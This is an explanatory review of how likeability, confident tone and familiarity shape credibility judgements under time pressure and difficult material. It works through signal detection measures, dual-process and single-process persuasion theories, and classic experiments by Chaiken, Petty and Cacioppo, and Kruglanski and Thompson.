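# How likeability, confidence and familiar phrasing affect credibility judgements under time pressure and complexity

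## Credibility cues and how their effects are measured

A credibility judgement is a person's estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, or of how far its source can be believed. People can rarely check news, advice, testimony or sales talk in full, so they rely partly on cues such as a likeable speaker, a confident tone or familiar phrasing. Many people assume that time pressure and difficult material increase this reliance.

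A patient with two minutes at a pharmacy counter asks whether a new painkiller is safe with the tablets she already takes. The pharmacist answers at once, fluently, without a "probably" or an "I think". She knows little pharmacology and has no time to look anything up. His manner is a *heuristic cue*, a feature that people use to judge credibility, other than the substance of the evidence.

*Cue weight* is how much a judgement changes when the cue changes but the content stays the same. In this example, it is how much less she would have believed the same answer if the pharmacist had given it hesitantly. *Cue validity* is how well the cue separates true claims from false ones in a given environment, which here is how much more often the pharmacist sounds sure when he is right than when he is wrong. The two may not match, because weight depends on the listener, while validity depends on the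 pharmacist and the questions people bring him.

A listener who judges a speaker only by his manner is using what Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, call heuristic processing. This means judging by simple rules, such as "experts know best", that easily noticed cues bring to mind. Systematic processing means examining the content and comparing it with what one knows, which takes effort, knowledge and time.

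### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose the patient hears many such claims, half of them true, and a confident manner leads her to believe more of them. She may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or she may only be more willing to call any claim true. The ability to tell true claims from false ones is *discrimination*. A general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, is *response bias*.

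Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study perception, separates the two. Imagine that each claim lands somewhere on a scale of apparent truth. True claims land higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the patient accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the groups; response bias is where she puts the threshold. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply the standard formulas to news, and they work equally well for drug advice. If H is the share of true claims that a person accepts and F the share of false claims that she accepts, then

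d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so .50 becomes 0 and .84 becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. A negative c means a leaning towards "true", and a positive c means a leaning towards "false".

In an invented example, the patient accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when the tone is neutral. z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29. A confident tone raises the two rates to 90% and 60%. z(H) is then 1.28 and z(F) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77. She tells true claims from false ones almost as well as before, but she accepts both more readily.

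Simpler measures lead to a different conclusion from the same numbers. Her accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, and the gap between the percentages of true and false claims she accepts shrinks from 40 points to 30. A researcher who looked only at the gap would report that confidence had reduced her ability to tell true claims from false ones by a quarter.

Ratings on a scale have the same problem. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled people rating true and false news from 1 to 7, with the distance between the two kinds fixed at one standard deviation. On average, true items scored 0.997 points above false ones when the modelled raters used the whole scale, 1.184 when they applied stricter thresholds, and 2.180 when they mostly gave 1s and 7s, although their ability to spot false news was the same in all three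 cases. Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve instead, which plots the acceptance of true items against the acceptance of false items at every possible cut-off. That area varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) gives a sense of realistic values. It pooled 206 documents on lie detection, with 24,483 judges. On average, people accepted 61% of truths and caught 47% of lies, so they believed 53% of lies. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.20 and a c of roughly −0.18. These values are approximate because the formulas should be applied to each person separately, but they put the typical judge far below the invented patient and show a mild leaning towards belief.

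The formulas assume that apparent truth varies as much among true claims as among false ones. They also don't work for perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction replaces a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims, so for someone who accepts all of 16 true claims, the proportion used is about .97.

A threshold away from zero can be appropriate. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, include the harm from each kind of error in the model, and the best threshold shifts when those harms differ. If wrongly believing "safe to combine" could put the patient in hospital, while wrongly doubting it only leads to a phone call, she is right to require strong evidence before believing it. A threshold is suspect when it shifts with something that carries no information.

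A cue can affect both discrimination and the threshold. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two earlier sets of experiments on news headlines and found that a match with the reader's politics lowered the threshold for calling a headline real. Having seen a headline before also lowered the threshold and reduced discrimination, although the reduction in discrimination was statistically significant in only one of the two studies and in the combined data. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat the effect of a political match as a separate factor, alongside discrimination and the overall threshold. The weight of a cue such as tone or likeability can likewise be measured as the difference between c with the cue and c without it.

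### How far a cue should move a belief

Whether that weight is too great depends on validity, and a likelihood ratio expresses validity in a form that a reader can use. It is the probability of the cue when the claim is true, divided by the probability of the cue when the claim is false:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

Suppose an adviser sounds sure on 80% of his right answers and 40% of his wrong ones. He is then twice as likely to sound sure when he is right, so a listener who initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should move to odds of two to one, or 67%, on hearing a sure tone. He sounds unsure on 20% of his right answers and 60% of his wrong ones, a ratio of one third, so hesitation should lower the same listener's estimate from 50% to 25%. If the answer initially had only a 10% chance of being right, a sure tone should raise the estimate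 only to about 18%.

This gives a standard for calling a listener too trusting. If the adviser's sure tone raises a listener's belief that he is right from 50% to 85%, the listener is treating that tone as nearly six times as common with right answers as with wrong ones, when for this adviser it is twice as common. If he sounded sure on 80% of his right answers and 80% of his wrong ones, the ratio would be 1 and his tone should not change anyone's belief. The same calculation works for an AI system if we know how often it sounds sure when it is right and when it is wrong.

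The invented patient accepts 90% of true and 60% of false claims made in a confident tone, and 80% and 40% of those made in a neutral one. With the adviser whose tone carries information, she accepts 88% of true and 48% of false claims overall, and her d′ is about 1.23, better than the 1.09 she manages on tone-free content. With the adviser who sounds confident on 80% of both true and false claims, she accepts 88% and 56%, and her d′ falls to about 1.02. Her d′ differs between the advisers even though her habits are the same, which is why Batailler and colleagues warn against confusing the accuracy that a trusted source brings in one setting with an ability to judge content.

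Researchers on lie detection have measured both the weight and the validity of cues. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which validity is the correlation between a cue and whether the speaker is lying, and use (their counterpart to weight) is the correlation between the cue and people's judgements. Detailed statements are less likely to be lies (−.20) and less likely to be judged lies (−.37). An uncertain voice correlates with lying at .14 and with being judged a liar at .43. People who seem competent are less likely to be judged liars (−.59, the strongest correlation with judgements of any cue listed), but seeming competent has almost no relation to honesty (−.02, from only three studies with 90 speakers).

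These numbers do not directly show that people give the voice three times the weight it deserves. Judgements in these studies are often averages over many listeners, which cancels individual noise and raises the correlation. A correlation is also weaker evidence than cue weight as defined above, because a speaker who sounds uncertain may also be telling a less detailed story. Only 56 of the 153 samples came from experiments in which researchers told speakers to show or suppress a particular behaviour.

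Hartwig and Bond's main result concerns where the errors come from. On the lens model, accuracy is a product:

accuracy = predictability of lying from the cues × predictability of judgements from the cues × match between the two sets of predictions

The cues people use to judge deceit match the cues that indicate it very closely, and people detect it poorly mainly because those cues are weak. This finding may not apply to the pharmacy, since a pharmacist who gets a drug interaction wrong is usually mistaken rather than lying, and honest error may sound quite different from deceit.

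Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, are more optimistic about people's ability to detect lies. In nine studies, they had people rate true and false statements, in some conditions on a single cue. In two of the studies, participants who could use any cues they liked barely distinguished truths from lies (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). Those who rated only the amount of detail in the same statements separated them by 1.11 standard deviations. The choice of cue also mattered. In a further study with video statements, ratings of detail differed by 1.73 between truths and lies, and ratings of gaze aversion by 0.21. Adding cues reduced accuracy. In the last two studies, people who relied on detail alone classified 59% and 66% of statements correctly, compared with 54% and 59% for people who weighed detail together with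 other cues.

So relying on a simple cue can be more accurate than making a judgement that seems more thorough, provided the cue is valid. A cue can also become less valid over time. If liars learned that people are more likely to believe detailed accounts, they would presumably add more detail, and relying on detail would then mislead.

### What haste could change

People often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a cue affects judgement, that haste lowers discrimination, and that haste raises cue weight. To show that a cue affects judgement, a researcher varies the cue and holds the content fixed. To show that haste lowers discrimination, she compares d′ with and without a time limit, which doesn't require a cue.

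An experiment can show that time pressure makes people rely more on a cue only if it varies both the cue and the time pressure and finds an interaction, meaning that the cue shifts judgements further under time pressure than without it. The patient's figures, extended with more invented numbers, illustrate the difference.

| Condition | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
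| No hurry, neutral tone | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| No hurry, confident tone | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Hurry, neutral tone | 72% | 50% | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| Hurry, confident tone, if cue weight stays the same | 86% | 68% | 0.61 | −0.77 |
| Hurry, confident tone, if cue weight rises | 93% | 82% | 0.56 | −1.20 |

Hurry roughly halves d′ in every case. Without hurry, the confident tone shifts c by about 0.47. If cue weight stays the same, the tone shifts c by about 0.48 under hurry, so there is almost no interaction. The patient judges less accurately, but tone sways her about as much. Hurry makes her rely on tone more only in the last row, where the shift is about 0.90.

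Acceptance percentages can hide a change in cue weight or suggest one that did not happen. Without time pressure, the confident tone adds 10 percentage points to the acceptance of true claims. Under time pressure it adds 14, even where cue weight stays the same. The extra four points arise because an equal shift of the threshold affects more claims near the middle of the normal curve than near its ends.

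Worse judgement under time pressure does not necessarily mean heavier reliance on cues. A hurried person who cannot examine the content may rely on an available cue instead, but she may also answer more randomly or be too rushed to take in the cue. The same applies when the material is difficult.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge 32 headlines, half of them true, and gave about half of the participants six seconds per headline. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before. The time limit reduced discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17, but barely changed the overall tendency to answer "false". The effect of familiarity on that tendency was 1.50 without the limit and slightly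 weaker, by 0.17, with it. Familiarity was self-reported, and headlines that people remember may differ from the rest in other ways, so a stricter test would have the researchers control which headlines each participant had seen before.

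## Theories of quick and careful judgement

The expectation that hurried people rely more on cues comes largely from research on persuasion. In the 1980s, Shelly Chaiken and, separately, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds in two ways, one careful and one quick. Chaiken's theory is called the heuristic-systematic model, and Petty and Cacioppo's is called the elaboration likelihood model. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, replied that there is only one way, and that earlier experiments had made it look like two. The theories often predict the same behaviour from a hurried reader, but for different reasons, and those reasons affect when haste should make people rely more on cues.

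### Thinking until confident enough

The heuristic-systematic model has two main principles. The least-effort principle is that people prefer the easier way of judging, other things being equal. The sufficiency principle is that they also want a certain level of confidence, called the sufficiency threshold. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that people try the cues first. If the cues leave them less confident than they want to be, they examine the content if they can.

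Suppose the patient at the pharmacy wants to be 90% sure that the new painkiller is safe with her other tablets before she takes it, and the pharmacist's manner makes her 70% sure. That gap gives her a reason to ask how the drugs interact. If she were buying hand cream, 60% might be enough, and she would rely on his manner alone. The gap grows when higher stakes raise the confidence she wants, or when something makes her doubt his manner as a cue and so lowers the confidence she has.

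Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) tested both. Their participants read a 450-word description together with a short statement of what other people thought. Participants who believed the task was important read carefully regardless of what the statement said. Those who believed it was unimportant read carefully only when the description contradicted the majority view. So even readers with little interest will make some effort if they notice that the cue and the content disagree.

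Careful thinking requires knowledge, time and free attention as well as motivation. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list time pressure among the conditions under which cues alone tend to guide judgement. But on the least-effort principle, a patient judges a pharmacist first by his manner, whether or not she is in a hurry. Hurry prevents the examination that would have followed, so it should increase the influence of his manner only if that examination would have reduced it.

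The rule that gives a cue its meaning must be available, accessible and applicable. It is available if the person has learned it and holds it in memory. It is accessible if it comes to mind at the right moment, perhaps because something has just reminded her of it. It is applicable if she regards it as a reliable guide in this case. A patient who thinks that pharmacists push whatever earns them most may notice a pharmacist's confident manner and give it no weight.

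Motivation can affect which cues people regard as reliable. In a 1998 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, Darke and colleagues told students that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a plan for comprehensive exams. The figure came from a poll of either 10 students or 1,000. Students the exams would affect gave more weight to the larger poll. Students who thought the plan was ten years off were equally persuaded by both. The motivated students still used the cue, but they took its validity into account. Haste might make people worse at this even if it didn't change how much weight they gave the cue on average.

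People who think carefully are not always trying to find the truth, and a cue that suits their purpose can still sway them. Chen and colleagues (1996) told participants that they would discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they already knew, and gave them a balanced essay to read first. Before this, some participants had read stories that brought to mind getting along with people, and others had read stories about reaching a correct opinion. The first group moved much closer to the partner's view, although both groups listed equally many thoughts about the issue.

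### How a cue and the content combine

In the heuristic-systematic model, quick and careful processing can happen together and combine in three ways. When the cue and the content agree, their effects can add up (*additivity*). When they conflict, the content can override the cue (*attenuation*). When the content is ambiguous, the cue can influence how people interpret it (*bias*).

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) varied argument strength, source credibility and task importance in one experiment with twelve conditions. Participants read a 450-word description of a new telephone answering machine, the "XT-100". The description contained strong arguments, weak ones or an ambiguous mixture, and supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine of product tests, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Half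 of the participants were told that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would count heavily and that the machine would be sold in their area. The rest were told that they were among many respondents, that individual opinions hardly mattered and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. Everyone then rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

Participants who thought the task unimportant followed the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. When the arguments were clear, those who thought the task important relied on the arguments if they conflicted with the source, and were influenced by both if they agreed. When the description was ambiguous, the source changed these careful readers' ratings directly and also changed their thoughts about the product, which were more favourable if the description came from *Consumer Reports*. Chaiken and Maheswaran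 concluded that a cue can bias careful reading when the evidence is ambiguous.

Letting cues about a source influence how one reads its text is not always a mistake, since a good magazine's description of a product deserves a more charitable reading than an advertisement. But the reader can end up counting the same cue twice. Suppose she thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an adviser's confident tone doubles the odds. She should now think it 67% likely. If the tone also makes a neutral text seem favourable to her, and she treats that impression as separate evidence that doubles the odds again, she ends up at odds of four to one, or 80%. Because she has read the whole text, she may well feel that she relied on its content.

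In a related experiment that supports the idea, Bohner, Chaiken and Hunyadi (1994, *The role of mood and message ambiguity*) put students in a happy or sad mood and gave them a message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' attitudes more than the happy students' and biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. Other research suggests that sad people read more carefully than happy ones. If so, the source had more effect on the students who were thinking harder. Bohner and colleagues called the test preliminary.

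Arguments can also bias how people judge their source. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* describes a 2003 study by Reimer in which good arguments persuaded people partly by making the source seem more expert. A listener may infer competence from some of what a speaker says and then trust the rest because of it.

### One variable in several roles

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) places persuasion on a scale from no thought about the content to a full examination of every argument. This examination is called *elaboration*, and it means relating the arguments to what one already knows about the issue. People who elaborate a lot take the "central route" to an opinion, while people who elaborate little take the "peripheral route", where a simple cue is enough to persuade them.

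The two routes differ in what a person thinks about as well as how hard they think. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice exam and picks "b" because he has already marked "c" twice. He may think hard about this choice, but he is on the peripheral route because he is not thinking about the question.

The same feature can also be an argument for one person and a cue for another. Snyder and DeBono (1985) used two advertisements for a chocolate-mint coffee with the same candlelit picture. One promised a cosy evening and the other described the flavours. People who cared a lot about the image they projected were willing to pay more for products sold on image, while people who cared less were willing to pay more for products sold on their qualities. Petty and Cacioppo regard both groups as taking the central route, because each examined what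 mattered to it about the product.

In this model a variable can affect persuasion in four ways. For example, an attractive woman might advertise a beauty product. A reader who gives the advertisement hardly any thought may like the product simply because they like her, so her looks act as a cue. A reader who thinks hard may treat her looks as an argument, since the product could have produced them. Her looks may also bias this reader's thinking by bringing favourable thoughts to mind more easily. A reader who is unsure whether the advertisement is worth their time may read it more closely because she is in it.

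Puckett and colleagues (1983), as summarised by Kruglanski and Thompson, found that people examined arguments more carefully when the source was socially attractive. Attractiveness increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. In signal detection terms, attractiveness shifts the threshold for agreement when it acts as a cue, but improves discrimination between good and bad arguments when it makes people read more closely.

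Petty and Cacioppo also propose a trade-off in which cues become relatively more important as people become less motivated or less able to examine arguments. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), who varied the quality of the arguments, the expertise of the source and whether the issue affected the participants personally. Argument quality had more influence on participants whom the issue affected, and expertise had more influence on the others.

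In Petty and Cacioppo's model, as one kind of processing increases, the other generally has less influence, whereas in Chaiken's model the two can vary independently. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the two routes of Petty and Cacioppo's model as mutually exclusive, which would separate the models more sharply. But Petty wrote in 1994, in a passage that Kruglanski and Thompson quote, that some mixture is likely at most points on the scale.

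### The single-process objection

Kruglanski and Thompson accept that people think more when they are motivated and able to, but they deny that cues and arguments work through different processes. Suppose a Dr Smith, a specialist on the environment, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener uses the argument, reasoning that freon should be banned because it thins the ozone layer and anything that does so should be banned. Another uses Dr Smith's expertise as a cue, reasoning that he is right about freon because he is an expert and experts are right. Both listeners apply an if-then rule to evidence to reach a conclusion. How much the evidence persuades them depends on how relevant it seems, how easily the rule comes to mind, how long and complex the information is, and when it appears. Both cues and arguments can vary in length and difficulty.

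In the experiments behind the two older theories, cues and arguments usually differed in length, order and difficulty. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed 13 prominent studies and judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all of them. In most, the cue also came first. A typical participant read a sentence or two about the speaker and then a page of arguments, so unmotivated participants could be expected to judge by the speaker alone. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the cue and the arguments were about equally long in two of the 13 studies. One of these was Chaiken's 1980 work on likeable sources, which led to the heuristic-systematic model.

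Kruglanski and Thompson made the cue about expertise long to separate the type of information from its difficulty. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, an expert on either university curricula or physical education for young children. They then read his letter in favour of compulsory final exams, which made four moderately weak arguments and two strong ones, and rated the plan from −4 to 4. In the first experiment, the exams would be introduced either at the students' own university or only at distant ones. In the second and third, they would always be introduced at the students' own university, and half of the students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The third experiment added a version in which two sentences, about 50 words in total, replaced the résumé.

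| Experiment and condition | Non-expert | Expert | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: long résumé, exams at own university | −0.95 | 0.22 | +1.17 |
| 1: long résumé, exams elsewhere | −0.01 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| 2: long résumé, no distraction | −0.74 | 0.71 | +1.45 |
| 2: long résumé, distraction | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.74 |
| 3: long résumé, no distraction | −1.05 | 0.81 | +1.86 |
| 3: long résumé, distraction | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.08 |
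| 3: two sentences, no distraction | −0.52 | 0.57 | +1.09 |
| 3: two sentences, distraction | −0.78 | 1.08 | +1.86 |

When the information about the source was long, expertise persuaded only students who had both a reason to read the information and enough attention to do so. This reverses the usual pattern, in which expertise matters most to people who are not thinking hard. When the information was short, distraction did not reliably change the effect of expertise.

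A fourth experiment, with 174 students, omitted the source and showed that arguments can have the same effect as cues. The students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and Kruglanski and Thompson varied the strength of each set separately. When the exams were at least ten years away, strong short arguments raised agreement from 0.93 to 2.20, while the strength of the long ones made almost no difference (1.51 against 1.59). When the exams might start the following year, the strength of the short arguments made little difference (1.12 against 1.32), while strong long ones raised agreement from 0.33 to 1.94.

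The fourth experiment is the most persuasive, because no information about a source can explain its result. In the other three, unmotivated or distracted students who read the long résumé liked the plan slightly better when the non-expert proposed it. In the third, that difference met the paper's somewhat relaxed criterion for significance, p < .06. Kruglanski and Thompson's theory predicts that expertise should have no effect under these conditions, but it does not explain a reversal. The groups were also small. The reported statistics for the third experiment imply about 126 students in eight conditions, or roughly 16 in each.

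Defenders of the older theories can answer by citing the original publications. Petty and Cacioppo allowed in 1986 that using a cue may involve complex reasoning, and defined an argument as any information in a message that helps people judge what matters to them about the issue. By this definition, a student who studies a page of credentials to decide whether a plan is sound could count as elaborating. Chaiken and her colleagues proposed in 1989 that people who care about an issue look harder for both cues and arguments, so a larger effect of expertise on motivated readers is compatible with their model.

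They could also argue that Whittaker's credibility biased how the students read his letter, since it mixed weak and strong arguments and a credible source biases how people read such messages. Kruglanski and Thompson anticipated this and looked at the thoughts that the students listed. With the long résumé, the students' general thoughts about the issue and the new arguments they came up with explained the results, but their thoughts about Whittaker's arguments did not. With the short description, thoughts about his arguments did explain the effect of expertise, as Chaiken and Maheswaran had found. This evidence is fairly weak, because the students listed their thoughts after rating the plan and may have been justifying their ratings.

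These answers defend the two-process theories but make them harder to test. If a résumé counts as a cue when it sways inattentive readers and as an argument when it sways attentive ones, no result of this kind can count against the theories unless researchers decide beforehand which it is. Testing the single-process theory similarly requires a measure of how difficult and how relevant each piece of information is that doesn't depend on how much it persuaded people. Kruglanski and Thompson asked students how much effort the materials took, but left relevance to later research.

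People take in tone, likeability and familiar phrasing almost at once, so the dispute matters less for these cues than for credentials. Kruglanski and Thompson themselves agree that the older theories work well when a brief cue precedes a longer message.

### Predictions for rushed readers and difficult text

When an easy cue accompanies a long text, all three theories predict that the content will influence a rushed reader less. They differ on whether the cue will influence the reader more. Petty and Cacioppo claim that cues become *relatively* more important, which can happen even if their absolute effect stays the same. Suppose that strong arguments raise an unhurried reader's agreement by 2 points more than weak ones do, and a confident tone raises it by 0.5. If hurry cuts the effect of the arguments to 0.5 and the effect of tone stays at 0.5, tone's share of the combined effect rises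 from a fifth to half.

Petty's later version makes the stronger claim that cues lose influence in absolute terms as people think more. His possible reasons include that the arguments outweigh the cue and that careful readers dismiss it as irrelevant. In either case, a rushed reader should give the cue more weight than an unhurried one. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, a time limit made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones and slightly weakened the effect of familiarity. This result fits the claim about relative importance better than Petty's later version.

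In the heuristic-systematic model, the effect of haste depends on the text and the importance of the topic. If the text is clear and contradicts the cue, haste prevents the reader from overriding the cue, so cue weight rises. If the text is ambiguous and the topic important, the cue influences an unhurried reader partly by biasing their thoughts about the text. Haste leaves less time for such thoughts, so cue weight could fall. If the topic is unimportant and nothing in the text noticeably conflicts with the cue, even an unhurried reader would rely on the cue, so haste should change little.

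Extra time may not help when a text is difficult. Petty and Cacioppo list comprehensibility among the factors that determine whether people can examine a message, and they expect readers who want to follow the arguments but cannot to rely on cues such as the source's credibility. In the heuristic-systematic model, difficulty can also lower readers' confidence and so make them work harder, if they have the time and knowledge to make progress. The cue can also affect how they interpret a text they only half understand. In the single-process theory, the effect of difficulty depends on whether the cue is easier to process than the text. A difficult text would increase the influence of a doctor's title, but not that of a long account of his research record.

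| Reader and material | Heuristic-systematic model | Elaboration likelihood model | Single-process theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed; easy cue, clear text that contradicts it | Cue weight rises | Cue matters more relative to the arguments | Cue matters more because it is easier |
| Rushed; easy cue, ambiguous text, important topic | Cue colours the text less, so its weight may fall | Cue biases thought less but matters more as a shortcut | Cue matters more because it is easier |
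| Unhurried; easy cue, text too hard to follow | Reader tries harder, then falls back on the cue | Reader falls back on the cue | Cue matters more because it is easier |
| Rushed; long credentials, one-sentence argument | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Argument matters more than the credentials |

Most of the experiments behind these predictions measured attitudes, such as support for an exam policy or liking for an answering machine, rather than judgements of whether a claim is true. Psychologists have separate theories for some of the cues that affect judgements of truth, such as the referential theory for repeated statements. Because attitude ratings have no correct answer, they can show that people distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, but not that they distinguish true claims from false ones.

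## Likeable sources

People often agree more readily with an adviser they like than with one they dislike, even if both are equally knowledgeable. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, suggested that they apply the simple rule that "people generally agree with people they like". They may have learned this rule from dealing with others, or it may come from a more basic association between liking people and being similar to them.

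This rule is about agreement, whereas "experts know best" is about truth. It can still be a reasonable guide in matters of taste, since a friend with similar preferences can probably predict which hotel someone will enjoy. But it is a poor guide to factual questions, such as whether two drugs interact.

### Pleasant and rude speakers

In Chaiken's first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. When asked how he liked working with undergraduates, he either praised them as responsible and mature or complained that they were irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular proposal, which was either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from semesters to trimesters.

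The students expected to come back for an interview and a group discussion. Some expected to discuss the topic they had just read about, which gave them a reason to form a careful opinion (high involvement). The others expected to discuss a different topic (low involvement). Chaiken analysed the answers of 183 students. The table shows how many points they moved towards the speaker's view on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

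| Involvement and speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments | Overall | Overall, about ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, likeable | 2.79 | 2.20 | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| High, unlikeable | 3.28 | 0.48 | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| Low, likeable | 3.16 | 1.98 | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| Low, unlikeable | 1.41 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Students with low involvement changed their opinions significantly more when the speaker was likeable, and the number of arguments had no significant effect on them. Likeability had no significant effect on students with high involvement, who changed their opinions significantly more when they read six arguments. These students also spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments.

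This pattern resembles the switch between quick and careful judgement that the theory predicts but does not establish it, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ. Likeability moved the less involved students by 1.41 points and the highly involved ones by 0.60. Tests of whether involvement changed the effects of likeability and the number of arguments gave p = .25 and p = .24, respectively. If involvement made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur about one time in four in each test.

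The highly involved students may still have been influenced somewhat by likeability. With six arguments, the unlikeable speaker changed their opinions slightly more than the likeable one did, but with only two, the likeable speaker changed them by 1.72 points more. The relevant interaction was only marginal (p < .10), so this could be noise. The pattern does fit Chaiken's suggestion, later in the paper, that even motivated readers turn to the source when the arguments don't give them enough to decide.

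About ten days after the experiment, a caller who claimed to be running a campus survey asked the students for their opinions again. Among less involved students who had read the likeable speaker, the shift in opinion had fallen from 2.59 to 1.65, while the highly involved students had barely changed. Chaiken's explanation is that people who adopt a view because of who holds it have few reasons of their own to keep it. But likeability now made a difference of 1.24 points among the highly involved students and only 0.65 among the others. This does not fit well with the idea that careful readers disregard the speaker, although the paper does not test the reversal separately.

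The second experiment, with 80 students at the University of Toronto, did find a significant interaction. An administrator who had moved from Vancouver either praised or criticised Toronto and its students, then argued for a trimester system that would start in 1981 or 1985. The likeable speaker gave one argument and the unlikeable speaker gave five. When the change was years away, students' opinions shifted 4.68 points toward the likeable speaker's position and 2.18 toward the unlikeable speaker's. When the change was close, the shifts were 2.78 and 3.73, a difference that was not significant.

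The likeable speaker led by 2.50 points among the less involved students but trailed by 0.95 among the more involved ones. Because he always gave fewer arguments, it is unclear whether the more involved students cared less about likeability, more about the other speaker's four extra arguments, or both. The result for the less involved students is easier to interpret. The likeable speaker persuaded them more with one argument than the other speaker did with five, so his manner, or the other speaker's rudeness, presumably made up for the missing arguments.

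Neither experiment included a neutral speaker, and the unlikeable speakers insulted the readers or their university. In the first experiment, the unlikeable speaker shifted the opinions of the less involved students by an amount that barely differed from zero. The results may therefore reflect a penalty for rudeness more than a reward for being pleasant, which matters when people are choosing between a friendly adviser and a merely businesslike one.

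To check whether people used the liking rule, Chaiken also asked the Toronto students how much they typically agreed with people they liked. She expected the less involved students to report more agreement. However, the highest average, 10.30 on a 15-point scale, came from highly involved students who had read the likeable speaker's single argument, while the two less involved groups averaged 8.75 and 8.95. The question was about a general habit, so it may not have captured what the students had just done. Still, their answers provide little direct support for the rule.

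### Liking or apparent expertise

Students in the first experiment liked the pleasant speaker more and also thought he was more expert, trustworthy, sincere and unbiased. Perhaps those who agreed with him were thinking "he seems to know what he's talking about" rather than "I like him".

The correlations support this interpretation. Students who rated the speaker as more expert changed their opinions more, whether their involvement was low (r = .29) or high (r = .25). Ratings of how attractive he was as a person (warm, likeable, friendly) had little relation to opinion change. When Chaiken analysed these ratings together with the students' thoughts and memory of the arguments, perceived expertise predicted opinion change only in the less involved group. She concluded that if these students used a simple rule, it was most likely about expertise.

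If likeability works by making a speaker seem expert, it should matter less when people have good information about the speaker's competence. A patient who knows that a brusque pharmacist has an excellent record, for example, wouldn't need to judge his competence from his manner. But if people simply agree with those they like, the effect would remain even when they have that information.

Chaiken's data cannot settle the question, partly because the students gave their opinions before they rated the speaker. Some may have found the arguments convincing and then decided he must be an expert. In Toronto, students rated the likeable speaker as less sincere than the unlikeable one, but he still changed the less involved students' opinions more. So a likeable speaker can apparently persuade people without seeming more sincere, but Chaiken did not ask these students about the speaker's expertise.

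### Famous endorsers

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, varied the source and the arguments separately and found the interaction that Chaiken's first experiment lacked. They showed 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. The Edge advertisement featured either two well-known athletes or two ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California. The version with strong arguments claimed, among other things, that the razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The version with weak arguments claimed that it came in various sizes, shapes and colours. Half of the students expected to choose a razor as a gift and to see Edge on sale locally. The others expected to choose toothpaste and thought Edge would be sold only on the East Coast.

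The students liked the athletes more than the ordinary people, by 6.06 to 3.64 on an 11-point scale. Among students expecting toothpaste, the athletes raised the razor's average rating from about 0.4 to 1.5 on a scale from −4 to 4. Among those expecting a razor, the athletes made no significant difference, while strong arguments raised the rating by about 3 points. Strong arguments also raised it by a little under 1 point in the toothpaste group, so even readers with no stake in the product did not rely on the endorsers alone. The effects of the athletes and of the arguments both differed significantly between the two groups.

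However, fame attracts attention as well as making people likeable, and the headline above the athletes, "Professional Athletes Agree", might suggest that people who know about sports equipment had compared razors. The athletes also didn't affect how likely students said they were to buy the razor, although strong arguments did. When students had no stake in the product, seeing the athletes made them less likely to recognise the brand name afterwards (70%, compared with 85%).

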